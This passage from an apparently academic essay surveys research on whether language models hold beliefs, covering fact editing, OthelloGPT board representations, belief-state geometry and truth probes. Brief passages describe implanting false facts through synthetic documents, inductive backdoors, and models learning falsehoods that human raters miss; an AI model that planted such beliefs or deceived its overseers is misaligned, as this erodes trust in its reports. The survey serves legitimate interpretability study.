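Some critics reject the first premise. Andy Clark, in *Beyond Eliminativism*, argues that a good high-level description can group together physically different mechanisms, and that talk of beliefs can be useful in this way without referring to discrete inner states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism* lists Daniel Dennett and John Heil among those who think the common-sense view of belief involves much less than the argument assumes, and an interpretationist about belief would agree.

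Clark also rejects the second premise. In *Do True Believers Exist?*, Stich says Clark tests whether a belief caused an action by asking whether the person would have acted without it. Someone who sees a car crash and dials 999 would not have dialled without believing there had been a crash, but would have dialled without believing that cats have fur. A belief can pass this test without being a separate inner part. Stich replies that the test fails when the person has another reason they could have relied on. Suppose Clouseau relied on his belief about the train. Without it, he might have remembered his belief about the hotel and reached the same conclusion, so the test would wrongly imply that the train belief played no role.

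Spare routes of this kind are common in language models. McGrath and colleagues found in 2023 that when they disabled one attention layer, a later layer often compensated. Deleting a component can therefore make it seem unimportant even when the model normally relies on it.

The argument took its picture of networks from Paul Smolensky's *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (1988), which described systems whose variables stand for features finer than the concepts people consciously use. But Smolensky too denied the second premise, at least the part about interpretation. Ramsey and his co-authors had claimed that the many networks that store "Dogs have fur" have nothing in common that a scientist could describe. Smolensky replied that they do have something in common, if one treats each network's weights as a point in space. For a network with 73 weights and offsets, the points that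 yield "true" for "Dogs have fur" fill a definite region of a 73-dimensional space. This shows that such networks are not an arbitrary collection, but it does not identify a part of the network that could act alone, because the whole set of weights determines whether the point is in the region.

Malcolm Forster and Eric Saidel's 1994 paper *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology* addresses the causal part of the 1990 argument, which assumes that if two representations use the same units and connections, both must be active whenever either is. The paper offers a network as a counterexample, but one can still dispute whether the parts of that network that act separately are truly distributed.

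Stich later stopped accepting the inference from "nothing is propositionally modular" to "there are no beliefs". Copernicus showed that earlier astronomers were badly wrong about the planets, but the planets still existed. Stich came to think that there is usually no determinate answer to how wrong a theory must be before the things it describes count as unreal. Whether anything is propositionally modular is a separate question, and unlike the question of whether beliefs exist, experiments can address it.

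### Two facts in two weights

The 1990 paper concedes that its argument would be in serious trouble if a network had a hidden encoding like a word processor's. A word processor may scatter the parts of a sentence across a computer's memory, yet someone who knows the addresses can erase that sentence and no other. The researchers thought it was up to critics to show that a network was likely to have such an encoding.

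A very small memory shows how such an encoding could work. It has two weights, and its output is their dot product with an input vector. A positive output means "Paris" and a negative one means "Rome". The input for the Eiffel Tower is (0.6, 0.8), and the input for the Colosseum is a perpendicular vector, (0.8, −0.6). To store both facts, we subtract the Colosseum's vector from the Eiffel Tower's, which gives the weights (−0.2, 1.4). Each weight contains a contribution from both facts.

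To move the Eiffel Tower to Rome, we subtract twice its vector. The weights become (−1.4, −0.2), so both have changed.

| Landmark | Input | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eiffel Tower | (0.6, 0.8) | 1, Paris | −1, Rome |
| Colosseum | (0.8, −0.6) | −1, Rome | −1, Rome |
| Louvre | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.68, Paris | −1.24, Rome |

The edit altered every weight but left the Colosseum's stored location exactly the same, so a fact can be spread over many weights and still be discrete. Daniel Haybron made a related point in 2000. According to the abstract on PhilArchive, he argued that any problem comes from storing several things in the same weights, not from spreading each of them over many weights. In this example, even shared weights are harmless as long as the inputs are perpendicular. The Louvre's input is close to the Eiffel Tower's, so the edit also changes the Louvre's stored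 location to Rome. Whether a language model's facts are discrete in this sense depends on how much their inputs overlap.

### Moving the Eiffel Tower

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) applied this idea to a real language model in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They first looked for where GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model, retrieves a fact, using a method they call causal tracing. This method involves running the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown".

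1. In the clean run, the model predicts "Seattle", and the researchers record all its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but put back one activation from the clean run, at one token and one layer, and measure how much of the probability returns.

They repeated the last step across tokens and layers for 1,000 facts. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single activation at the last token of the subject, around layer 15 of 48, brought back 8.7 points, which is a large share for one vector but less than half of the loss. In that region, the small networks that process each token separately mattered more than attention.

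The researchers then treated a weight matrix in one of these small networks as a memory like the one above. A vector *k* for the subject goes in, and a vector *v* carrying information about it comes out. To edit a fact, they search for a new output *v\** that makes the model give the new answer, and change the matrix *W* to

*W*′ = *W* + (*v\** − *Wk*)(*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ / (*k*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*)

Multiplying *W*′ by *k* gives exactly *v\**. The matrix *C* summarises which inputs are common in ordinary text, and it reduces the change along directions that other subjects use heavily. If *C* has no effect, the formula reduces to the subtraction in the example.

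In their best-known demonstration, they edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then gave Rome as the location in response to differently worded prompts, and used it in longer passages about the tower. This looked very much like the hidden encoding that Ramsey and his co-authors had said their critics would need to find.

### Where the edit works and where it does not

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Peter Hase and colleagues found that tracing results did not help identify the best layer for overwriting a fact, although they should if tracing finds where the model stores the fact. Edits also succeeded in layers where tracing had found little. The researchers tried several other tasks, including erasing a fact and amplifying it. In one of them, tracing results were somewhat related to success, but knowing which layer was edited was a far better predictor.

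Every layer of the model adds its output to the same residual stream, so a large enough addition at one layer can outweigh what the others contribute. A successful edit therefore shows that a layer can change the answer, but doesn't establish that the answer originally came from that layer. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) extends this point beyond facts with a case in which well-chosen edits at random locations changed behaviour as much as retraining the whole model.

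This weakens the claim that a fact is stored in one place, but not yet the claim that it is functionally discrete, since the word processor's sentence wasn't stored in one place either. How editing one fact affects others is more relevant to whether facts are functionally discrete.

Edits tend to work in one direction only. Meng and colleagues acknowledged that a model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from the same fact stated with Seattle first, so changing both takes two edits. This is because the formula changes the output for one subject's vector, and a prompt that starts from the city may never produce that vector. Ordinary training has a similar limitation. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained models on invented statements, such as that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*. When asked who composed *Abyssal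 Melodies*, the models did no better than chance. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time but, given the parent, could name the celebrity only 33 per cent of the time. Models could easily reverse a statement when it was in the prompt.

These results count against discreteness because the stored unit seems to be smaller than a proposition. A network can store "A is B" without storing "B is A", even though both express the same fact. The 1990 argument gave a different reason, that a network stores everything together.

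Editing a fact in a model also often leaves the facts that follow from it unchanged. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. For example, if a model learns that someone has a new son, its answer about the siblings of that person's daughter should change as well. Editing methods frequently failed to make such changes, and stating the new fact in the prompt worked better.

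The missing consequences are not further evidence against modularity, because Ramsey and his co-authors explicitly allow for them. On their account, Henry can believe that the keys are in the refrigerator and still search the bedroom. But the missing consequences do put in doubt whether the edit produced a belief at all, since a belief should guide what the model works out next. In 2024, Niu and colleagues showed that the same kind of editing could alter grammatical patterns, and similarly concluded that the patterns in these weights do not amount to knowledge.

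### Facts that spread

Editing methods have done worse in later tests. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that methods with a reported success rate of about 97 per cent succeeded only 38.5 per cent of the time under realistic conditions. Earlier tests had often fed the model the correct answer word by word, which revealed both its content and its length. The methods also failed badly when the researchers made 1,000 edits in succession. A model that stored facts completely separately should tolerate that many small changes, so this looks like the Louvre problem on a large scale, although crude editing methods may be partly responsible.

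Ordinary training on a new text can also change a model's responses to unrelated prompts. In *How New Data Permeates LLM Knowledge and How to Dilute It*, Sun and colleagues (2025) taught models short, strange texts and then tested them on other subjects. A model that had learned an odd statement involving the colour vermilion might then describe unrelated things as vermilion. The effect was stronger when the model had found the key word more improbable before training, so the researchers could predict it in advance. They could also reduce it by at least half without preventing the model from learning the text.

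Some changes spread much further. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained a model to use outdated names for birds. It then behaved as though it were the nineteenth century, even on subjects unrelated to birds, and cited the telegraph as a major recent invention. Unlike in the vermilion case, this change follows a recognisable inference, since a text that uses old bird names is probably old. But nobody could have removed the claim that it is the nineteenth century from the training data, because the data never contained it.

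The most encouraging results for stored beliefs come from training a model on many artificial documents that take a fact for granted. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) compared this with other ways of implanting false facts. It tested whether the model used the fact in estimates several steps removed from it, kept to the fact when challenged, and, according to probes, represented it like genuine knowledge. Direct edits to the weights did poorly. Training on the documents often passed all three tests, except when the fact contradicted basic knowledge about the world.

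Training can give a model something that behaves much like a belief. But the successful method teaches the fact in many wordings and settings, which we would expect to be necessary if a belief consisted of many associations that happen to agree. The method's success doesn't show that these associations merge into a single item, and the dependence on background knowledge suggests that the new fact is not independent of the old ones.

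### Stored facts and active ones

Clouseau's question, which of two beliefs was responsible, has an answer in at least some language models. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. In one route they found, "Dallas" activates a representation of Texas, which together with a representation of capitals leads to "Austin". When they replaced the Texas representation with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". They also found a more direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin". The two routes resemble Clouseau's two beliefs, and the researchers could estimate how much each contributed on that occasion instead of relying only on what would have happened without it.

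This is good evidence for the causal part of propositional modularity, which Ramsey and his co-authors thought made no sense for distributed networks. But the researchers estimate that their method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The Texas representation is also active only while the model processes the prompt, so it is not a belief by the 1990 standard, which requires beliefs to last.

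Semantic interpretability holds in a weaker form, for concepts but not for whole propositions. Researchers can identify a representation of "Texas" in a network's activations, but they have to infer the proposition that Dallas is in Texas from the way the representation of "Dallas" leads to that of "Texas". No one has found a sentence-like item for that proposition in the weights.

Functional discreteness, the idea that beliefs can be gained or lost one at a time, has the least support. Researchers can change one answer with a small edit to a model's weights, so the 1990 paper was wrong to treat distributed storage as ruling it out. But the edit may not change the answer when the question is reversed, so it changes something narrower than a belief, and it can also alter answers that should be unaffected. Better editing methods might reduce these side effects, but they would not by themselves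 explain why a model can give a fact in one direction and not the other.

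## A network that tracks the Othello board

The facts in the previous section stay the same from one prompt to the next. A belief about the position in a board game has to change with every move, so a network could not simply store it in its weights. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a network trained only to predict moves would form such beliefs.

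They chose Othello, in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so the list of moves directly shows which squares are occupied but not who owns them.

The researchers turned each move into one of 60 tokens, one for every square except the four in the centre, which are filled at the start. They trained an eight-layer transformer to predict the next token, without giving it the rules or the layout of the board. They trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 140,000 championship games. Neither was trained to win, unlike the game-playing agents in a later section.

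On games it had not seen, the version trained on random games ranked an illegal move as the most likely 0.01 per cent of the time. The version trained on championship games did so 5.17 per cent of the time, and an untrained network 93 per cent. To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues removed every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves and trained a new network on the rest. Its error rate on ordinary games was only 0.02 per cent.

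### Black and white, or mine and yours

The researchers next trained probes to read each square as black, white or empty from the network's activations. Linear probes were wrong at least 20 per cent of the time, not much better than on a network with random weights. Non-linear probes, which were small two-layer networks, reduced the error to 1.7 per cent. The same non-linear probes were wrong about 26 per cent of the time on the random network, so they can't simply have worked out the board from a record of the moves, as the flexible maps did with untrained Pythia models. The trained network must have computed most of it. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board in an essentially non-linear form.

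This conclusion depended on the labels. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes to read each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty", where "mine" means belonging to the player whose turn it is. These probes were 99.6 per cent accurate, compared with 75 per cent for linear probes with the old labels and 98.7 per cent for non-linear ones.

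Simple algebra shows why the old labels failed. Suppose that two coordinates of the activation are *u*, which is +1 if a disc is mine and −1 if it is yours, and *t*, which is +1 if it is black's turn and −1 if it is white's. The disc is black when *u* and *t* are equal and white when they differ. A linear probe computes a score *au* + *bt* + *c*, which should be positive for black and negative for white. The two black cases have scores *a* + *b* + *c* and −*a* − *b* + *c*, which add up to 2*c*. The two white scores also add up to 2*c*, so the black scores can't both be positive while the white ones are both negative. This is exclusive-or again, which only a non-linear probe can compute. Roughly half the squares are empty over a game, so a probe that identified the empty squares and assigned colours to the rest at random would also be about 75 per cent accurate.

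The new labels reflect how the network works. Some of its attention heads attend only to every second move, so they track one player's moves and not the other's. In hindsight this makes sense, because the rules are the same for both colours and whether a move is legal depends only on which discs are mine and which are yours.

A failed linear probe can therefore mean that the researcher tested for the wrong property. Nanda and colleagues call this the danger of projecting our preconceptions, and give an example from physics. A network that computes gravitational force might have a neuron whose activation is the square of the distance between two objects. One could call this a non-linear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance, which is the quantity Newton's formula uses. The choice of description is partly up to the interpreter, but the network's computation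 gives reasons to prefer one over another.

### Flipping one square

Researchers test whether the network uses the board by changing one square in its activations and checking whether its predictions fit the altered board. For example, suppose black has just played C5 as the first move of the game. It is now white's turn, so "mine" means white.

| | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | | | | | |
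| 4 | | *legal* | yours | mine | |
| 5 | | yours | yours | yours | |
| 6 | | *legal* | | *legal* | |

White has three legal moves: C4, C6 and E6. C6, for example, traps the disc on D5 between C6 and E4. Now suppose we change D5 from "yours" to "mine" in the network's representation of the board. C6 becomes illegal because it no longer traps anything. D3, F5 and B5 become legal, because each now traps a disc against D5. C4 and E6 are still legal. If the network relies on this representation, its top five predictions should now be B5, C4, D3, E6 and F5, although the list of moves it received has not changed.

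Nanda and colleagues make this change by adding a constant multiple of the square's "mine" direction to the residual stream at each layer. Li and colleagues had used a more laborious method, gradually adjusting the activations until the non-linear probe's prediction changed to the new colour, then repeating the edit in successive layers. The repetition was necessary. In one case they describe, the layer after the first edit restored the original colour, presumably because unedited information about the moves still reached it.

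Both teams tested their method on 1,000 positions at a time. They counted one error for each of the network's top predictions that was illegal on the altered board, and one for each move legal on that board that was missing from the top predictions.

| Experiment | Average errors without the edit | Average errors with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, one disc flipped | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| The same, on boards no legal game can reach | 2.59 | 0.06 |
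| Nanda and colleagues, one disc flipped | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Nanda and colleagues, one disc erased | 2.73 | 0.02 |

The results for unreachable boards are the most impressive. The altered board in the example is one of these, since black's move to C5 always turns D5 black. Such positions never occurred in training, yet the network predicted the right moves for them. The edits also show that the network's representation can be wrong, which was Jacqueline Harding's extra condition for representation. When an edit gives the network a false board, it predicts moves that suit that board.

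These findings have held up in later studies, so the board representation is unlikely to be a quirk of one network. Baldwin (2024), in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT’s Emergent Representations*, rebuilt the linear probes and reports near-perfect edits from simple changes along their directions. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the decoding results to seven kinds of language model, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They report up to 99 per cent accuracy without using labelled boards to find the match, and very similar board features across the models.

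### Many local rules

A rival account is that the network has no general method for tracking the board, only a large collection of local rules that usually give the right answer. Researchers who analysed the network in 2024 found one such rule in a single neuron. If a player has just moved to A4 and B4 and C4 already have discs on them, the neuron pushes the representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". It does not do this for equivalent positions elsewhere on the board. It also makes mistakes when B4 or C4 belongs to the other player, and later layers have to correct them.

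Other neurons detect line patterns that can make a move legal. Othello has 1,036 such patterns. The researchers found neurons in the later layers that each detected a small group of them almost perfectly, and together these neurons covered about three-quarters of the patterns. Removing one of these neurons usually made the corresponding move slightly less likely. This resembles the account of arithmetic in Llama3-8B, where many crude rules together pick out an answer. The researchers could not rule out that the network also has a more compact method for finding legal moves.

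The design of a transformer makes local rules hard to avoid. A person would update the board after each move. Nanda and colleagues point out that a transformer would need one layer per move to do this, up to 60, and this one has only eight. It has to work out the board from the whole list of moves within those eight layers, so a collection of partial rules that correct each other may be a good solution.

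The network also doesn't always need the whole board to predict legal moves. Nanda and colleagues compared the earliest layer at which the probes read all 64 squares correctly with the earliest at which the network had all the legal moves right. From about the middle of the game onwards, the legal moves sometimes came first, and this became more common towards the end. A simpler method probably works then, because few empty squares are left and most of them are legal moves. Flipping a disc in the board representation late in the game still changed the predictions as expected, with 0.11 errors on average compared with 1.99 without the edit, so the representation affects late moves, although it doesn't fully explain them. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network has several circuits for the same task.

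The evidence for local rules and for a board is compatible, because the two concern different parts of the process. The rules describe how the network works out who owns each square and which moves are therefore legal. The probes and edits show that the network represents the results in one set of directions, which its later parts use. The neuron for A4 writes to the same directions that the probes use. The accounts conflict only if having a model of the board requires a single general procedure for updating it, which the network doesn't seem to have.

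In practice, it matters whether the rules together produce a consistent board. Legal next moves are weak evidence of this. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates why with a version of Connect Four that has seven columns of 1,000 squares and continues until the board is full. A program that picks a column at random uses no information about the board, but its moves are legal in more than 99 per cent of positions because columns are rarely full.

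### A map of Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues proposed two better tests, called compression and distinction. To pass the compression test, a model should accept the same continuations after two sequences that lead to the same state of the world. The distinction test uses sequences that lead to different states, and the model should accept continuations after one that it rejects after the other.

They applied both to transformers trained on routes through Manhattan, based on taxi rides. Each route consisted of a starting point, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" or "east". By the usual standards, a model trained on shortest routes had learned the map. It found the shortest path between new pairs of points 97 per cent of the time, nearly all its turns were legal, and a linear probe could read the current intersection from its activations 91 per cent of the time.

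It did badly on the new tests, scoring 0.10 out of 1 for compression. After two different routes to the same intersection, with the same destination, it usually accepted different continuations. A model trained on random walks through the city did much better on distinction, scoring 0.99 or above, but scored only 0.50 for compression.

The researchers then drew the map implied by each model's routes, adding a street only when a route required it. The random-walk model's map had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. The researchers also drew a map from true routes with random mistakes added at the same rate. That map was much closer to the real one, so the model's errors were not just occasional random mistakes in following an otherwise accurate map.

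The inconsistency affected how well the models handled detours. When the researchers replaced 1 per cent of the shortest-route model's turns with the legal turn to which it assigned the lowest probability, the share of valid routes fell from 99 to 66 per cent. With 10 per cent replaced, it fell to 6 per cent. The random-walk model still completed about half its routes with 75 per cent of turns replaced.

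Vafa and colleagues also tested both Othello networks from the original study. The one trained on random games passed, scoring 0.98 for compression and at least 0.99 for distinction, and it finished nearly all its games legally even when they replaced half its moves. The championship network scored zero for compression, and only about 5 per cent of its games stayed legal when they replaced a tenth of its moves at random. So the first network's local rules, whatever they are, together give a consistent account of the board. Non-linear probes could read the board from the championship network about 90 per cent of the time even though it has no such account, so a good probe score does not show that a network has one.

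Training on random games and random walks produced more consistent models than training on expert games and efficient routes, probably because the random data covers more of the possible situations. Someone who sees only the best route between two points has little need to learn what happens after a wrong turn. Ordinary human data is also far from random, which is a reason to doubt that a network trained on it will contain a world model.

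### Teaching the network something new

A consistent model of the world should also help a network learn new tasks about that world. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. The transformer predicted new orbits almost perfectly. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, and used a formula-searching program to find the law its predictions followed.

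In Newton's law, the force is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses and *r* is the distance between them. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. When the researchers gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same program recovered Newton's law every time.

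The test may be partly unfair. A planet's orbit hardly depends on its own mass, but the force on it does, so the positions may not contain enough information to work out the force. A program that searches for formulas could also find a different one in each sample because the network's force predictions were poor, even if the network wasn't using five separate laws. The safer conclusion is that predicting orbits very accurately didn't give this network a usable concept of force, which Kepler also lacked when he described orbits accurately.

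Vafa and colleagues gave each Othello board an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, and trained networks on a small sample of these labels. A network that relied on the board should give the same label to any two games that reach the same position. A transformer already trained to predict Othello moves scored 0.70, where 1 is perfect, no better than the 0.71 scored by one with no previous training. When they trained Mamba, a network of a different design, to output the whole board, the boards it produced often had some wrong squares but still allowed the right set of legal moves. It seemed to have recovered enough of the board to determine which moves were legal.

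These labels are a harsh test, because a network's activations may contain the board along with much else, such as the order of the moves, and further training can use any of it. But networks that scored better on this kind of test also tended to be better at learning natural properties of the board, such as which player has more discs. So the representation that passes the flipping test in one task may not be the one the network uses in the next. By the definition of belief used here, the network has something like beliefs about the board when it predicts moves, but it is less clear that it has such beliefs about Othello in general.

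### Beliefs that come in degrees

A list of Othello moves determines the board position, so the network doesn't need to represent any uncertainty about it. In most prediction tasks, the evidence fits several possibilities, and an ideal observer would give each a probability. Chalmers calls these degrees of belief "credences". He also counts map-like representations as attitudes in his generalised sense, so a representation of a board or a set of probabilities can qualify without taking the form of a sentence.

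In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) looked for credences in small transformers. They trained these on data from hidden Markov processes, which move between hidden states and produce a visible token at each step. One simple example cycles through three states, producing a 0, then a 1, then either digit with equal probability. An observer who knows the rules but starts at an unknown point in the cycle has to work out which state comes next.

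At first each state has a probability of 1/3. Suppose the first digit is 1. The "0" state could not have produced it, the "1" state was certain to, and the random state had a chance of 1/2. Multiplying each starting probability by the chance of a 1 gives 0, 1/3 and 1/6. These add up to 1/2, so we divide by 1/2 to get 0, 2/3 and 1/3. The process then moves on one state, so the next digit has a 2/3 probability of being the random one and a 1/3 probability of being the fixed 0. The same steps apply to each new digit.

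| Digits so far | Next is the fixed 0 | Next is the fixed 1 | Next is random | Chance that the next digit is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

Three of the rows give the same prediction for the next digit but describe very different states of knowledge. After 1, 0, 1 the observer knows where the cycle is and that the digit after next will be 0, whereas at the start the observer has no information about where the cycle is. Distinguishing these states is useful even in a network trained to predict only the next digit, because the difference will affect later predictions.

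Three probabilities that add up to 1 can be drawn as a point in a triangle, with certainty at the corners. For a process called Mess3, which also has three hidden states, the points representing an ideal observer's beliefs about the hidden state form a fractal. Shai and colleagues calculated this pattern in advance, then used linear regression to look for it in the residual stream of a transformer trained on the process. They found it in a two-dimensional slice of the 64-dimensional residual stream.

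Regression can produce a pattern that isn't there, so the researchers ran several checks. The fractal appeared gradually during training. It still appeared when they fitted the regression on 20 per cent of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled which belief went with which input, the points collapsed to the centre of the triangle.

Another process produces two random digits followed by their exclusive-or. It has 36 distinct belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next digit. Distances between the ideal beliefs closely matched distances between the transformer's activations, with an R² of 0.95 (1 would be a perfect match). Distances between next-digit predictions matched them much less well, with an R² of 0.31. The network had therefore kept differences between beliefs that don't affect its next prediction. No single layer contained the whole pattern,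 and the researchers found it only by combining activations from every layer.

The theory explains why a network might represent the Othello board. In a game where nothing is hidden, the position determines which continuations are possible, so the ideal observer's belief is the board. The theory does not explain why the representation should be linear. A hand-built transformer solves the exclusive-or process perfectly without representing its beliefs linearly, so the linear form seems to come from training rather than the task. A 2024 follow-up by another researcher found the same patterns in recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time.

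The evidence for credences is weaker than the evidence for the Othello board because it comes only from decoding. Shai and colleagues did not move a point in the triangle to see whether the predictions changed accordingly, and they did not find a circuit that performs the updating. The processes they studied also had only three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. Board games and ordinary language have far more possible situations than a residual stream has dimensions, so a network that tracked them would have to compress its beliefs. The theory does not yet predict which distinctions the network would lose.

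## Probes for what a model takes to be true

The probes in the previous section decoded beliefs about an Othello board, and researchers could check every reading against the real position. Language models process statements on any subject. A model might have one general internal marker that separates the statements it takes to be true from those it takes to be false, a different marker for each subject, or no marker. A general marker would be useful because a model's words are an unreliable guide to what it takes to be true. Models trained to imitate people repeat common misconceptions, and models trained to please human raters can learn to write falsehoods that the raters don't notice. A probe for the marker would let researchers compare a model's output with what it represents as true.

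### Searching without labels

A probe can be trained on statements that people have labelled true or false, but people can't supply labels where a model can tell true from false better than they can. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed contrast-consistent search, a method that needs no labels. It relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true.

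1. Write out each yes-or-no question with both answers, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Run both versions through the model and record the activation at the last token.
3. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" version and the average "No" activation from every "No" version, to remove the trivial difference between the two words.
4. Train a linear probe that turns each activation into a probability of being true, *p*⁺ for the "Yes" version and *p*⁻ for the "No" version.

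Training minimises the sum of two terms. The consistency term, (*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻))², is zero when the probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve this by always answering 0.5, so the confidence term, min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)², penalises any pair in which neither probability is close to zero. For the question about cats, four possible probes would score as follows:

| *p*⁺ | *p*⁻ | Consistency | Confidence | Total loss |
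|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |

The last two probes have the same loss although they disagree about whether cats are mammals. The method sorts statements into two groups but does not determine which group contains the true ones. Burns and colleagues used whichever choice gave the higher accuracy, so a score could not fall below 50 per cent.

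Across five models and ten sets of questions, the probes were right 71.2 per cent of the time on average. The models' own answers, adjusted for any bias towards "yes" or "no", were right 67.2 per cent of the time, and probes trained with labels reached 83.7 per cent. The researchers also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt to encourage the models to give more wrong answers. Most models were unaffected, but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent. The probe's accuracy on UnifiedQA did not fall, so it seemed to detect what the model represented as true even when the model's answers were wrong.

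### The most prominent feature

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, showed that the loss does not favour knowledge over any property that a question can have or lack, such as containing the letter *z*. A probe could give *p*⁺ = 1 and *p*⁻ = 0 for questions with a *z*, and the reverse for all others. Every pair would add up to 1 and include a zero, so the loss would be zero, the best possible score, and the probe would meet the method's definition of knowledge while detecting only the letter *z*.

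This proof has a gap similar to the one in the theorem about alignment maps for small networks. It shows that a perfect probe for any property exists in principle, but not that such a probe can be linear or that training will find it. The researchers therefore tested what training finds, mostly with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights.

In the first experiment, a probe had to sort film reviews into positive and negative. Adding either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to each prompt reduced accuracy on the reviews to 50 per cent. Many of the probes instead identified the added word perfectly, but others that differed only in their random starting weights did not.

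In a more realistic version, the prompt included a remark such as "Alice thinks it is positive", with the opinion again chosen at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the reviewer's. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a probe could do this without representing Alice, by detecting whether the word "positive" or "negative" in her remark matched the one at the end of the prompt.

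That explanation doesn't work for another of their experiments, which asked for the topic of a text. The prompt showed Alice answering correctly except when the topic was a company, because she disliked capitalism. Although she had not yet given an opinion on the final text, almost half of the probes gave the wrong answer she would be expected to give when that text was about a company. They did well on other topics.

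The consistency requirement made little difference. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique that finds the direction along which the data vary most, ignores consistency but made similar predictions when applied to the differences between paired activations. An earlier reanalysis by Emmons had found it 97 to 98 per cent as effective as the method with the requirement. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that the method removes the most prominent difference within the pairs, between "Yes" and "No", and relies on the next most prominent one being knowledge.

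### Sentences with "not"

Labels alone do not solve the problem. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt a method by Azaria and Mitchell, who had trained small networks on activations from labelled statements about animals, cities, companies and other subjects. Almost none of these statements contained a negation. Levinstein and Herrmann's test used LLaMA 30b and included negated sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The ranges in the table cover three layers of the model.

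| Test statements | Original statements | Negated, with no negations in training | Negated, with other negations in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would have scored 50 per cent. Most of the probes in the third column did worse than that, as expected if they often classified a sentence and its negation the same way. The results in the last column are more worrying, because those probes did little better than chance even though they were trained on the original version of every test sentence and on hundreds of negated sentences about the other subject.

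Contrast-consistent search failed differently. Its loss was close to zero, but its accuracy was between 50 and 57 per cent. In two of the three layers, the probe gave an average probability of at least 0.97 to sentences without a negation and less than 0.04 to sentences with one. It had learned to detect the word "not", so its outputs were consistent and confident but provided no information about truth.

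### A direction for truth

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) responded to these failures by choosing their training statements more carefully. They used simple templates, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and included the negation of each statement. For their preferred probe, they averaged the activations for the true statements and for the false ones, and took the difference between the two averages as the direction.

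Including negations helps because it separates truth from word association:

| Statement | True? | Place names closely associated? |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | yes | yes |
| Paris is in Japan | no | no |
| Paris is not in France | no | yes |
| Paris is not in Japan | yes | no |

In the first two rows, truth and association coincide, so a probe could learn either. Across all four rows, half of the true statements and half of the false ones contain closely associated names. Subtracting the average for one group from the average for the other therefore removes the effect of association but keeps that of truth.

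The same design separates truth from probability. After "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B gives "France" a higher probability than any other country, although it makes the sentence false. The correlation between truth and the probability of the text was 0.85 for ordinary statements about cities and −0.63 for the negated statements. Probes trained only to tell likely text from unlikely text did worse than chance where likely statements tended to be false, so the truth direction does not just measure how likely a sentence is.

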